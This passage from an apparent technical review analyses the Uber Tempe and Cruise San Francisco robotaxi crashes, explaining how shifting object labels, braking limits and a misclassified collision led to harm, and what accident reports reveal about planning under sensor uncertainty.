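| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
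| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions kept changing. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road.

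The software never labelled the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Even with the correct label, the software would not have assigned her a goal, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had kept that label for long enough.

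The car could have stopped in time. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, it was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, more than three seconds after the first detection.

The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. By then, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow full braking merely to reduce the impact speed. The software instead sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

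The human operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The perception error was therefore only one of several failures that led to the death.

### A misjudged collision in San Francisco

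On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with the California regulator that included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

The taxi's software had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. It checked whether either would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the report's separate timelines. The other car hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. About a second after that first collision, the taxi's tracking of her became intermittent, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her.

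She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have avoided hitting her. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later, after it detected that the space ahead was occupied. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the software should have treated the earlier collision as a sign of danger and that an immediate response could have prevented the impact.

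Accounts differ less on what happened next. The taxi's collision detector wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which triggered a move to the edge of the road instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for another place to stop. It moved off about 0.05 seconds after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again because its wheels were turning at different speeds, not because it had recognised a person underneath.

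Exponent found that the pedestrian's changing labels did not affect this second movement, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The important error was in her estimated position, which a confusion matrix for object labels would not have revealed. That error led the software to misidentify the type of collision.

A planner that kept some probability on a person being under the car could have compared the two possible mistakes. Suppose that staying in the lane has an expected loss of 1 and dragging a trapped person has a loss of 1,000. Moving is worthwhile only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 0.1%. So low a probability would be hard to justify just after a collision with someone the tracker had lost. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for approval from a remote operator.

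California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the collision detector could make a vehicle pull over after a crash when it should not. NHTSA was also investigating whether Cruise vehicles took enough care around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks.

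### Where the accidents depart from the models

Of these systems, only ACAS X has a published design that plans with a belief. According to the NTSB, Uber's software gave each object one label at a time and predicted its path from that label. The public version of Exponent's analysis redacts most of the description of Cruise's planner, so it does not show how the planner handled uncertainty. The two accidents show how estimation errors can affect how a vehicle is controlled, but they are not evidence that belief-based planning fails.

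Evidence from vehicles in service reveals errors that the usual sensor models leave out. In Tempe, the detector's mistakes kept changing, unlike the repeated mistakes in the corridor, and each new label removed information about the woman's movement. A detector that called her a bicycle every time would at least have preserved her earlier positions. The proofs and simulations that use a fixed observation model do not represent this effect, because in them a wrong label changes only the belief and erases no other measurements.

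A Bayes filter would have kept the motion history, but it would still have ruled out the right prediction if its model wrongly assigned zero probability to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Analyses of how much sensor error a policy can tolerate take the list of possible movements as given.

Accident reports are much less useful for estimating how often such errors occur. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip had the same independent risk, one fatal crash in 50,000 trips would be consistent with a rate from one in 9,000 to one in two million. Even that range assumes the software and conditions stayed the same. Few of the trips may have included the relevant situation, since a one-day count near the crash site recorded only 66 pedestrians.

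The reports also cannot show what a more robust planner would have done. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated how the braking system would have responded, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it did not test the part of the system that had failed.

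After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow full braking to reduce the severity of an impact. Uber said the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This claim concerns an accident that Uber had already studied, and it does not show how often the new version would brake unnecessarily.

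Unnecessary braking is also dangerous because a vehicle behind may not stop in time. In 2024, Cruise issued a recall for unexpected braking after NHTSA investigated reports of hard braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists the cause only as "NR", so other designers cannot tell from that entry whether the vehicles detected obstacles that were not there or reacted too strongly to real ones.
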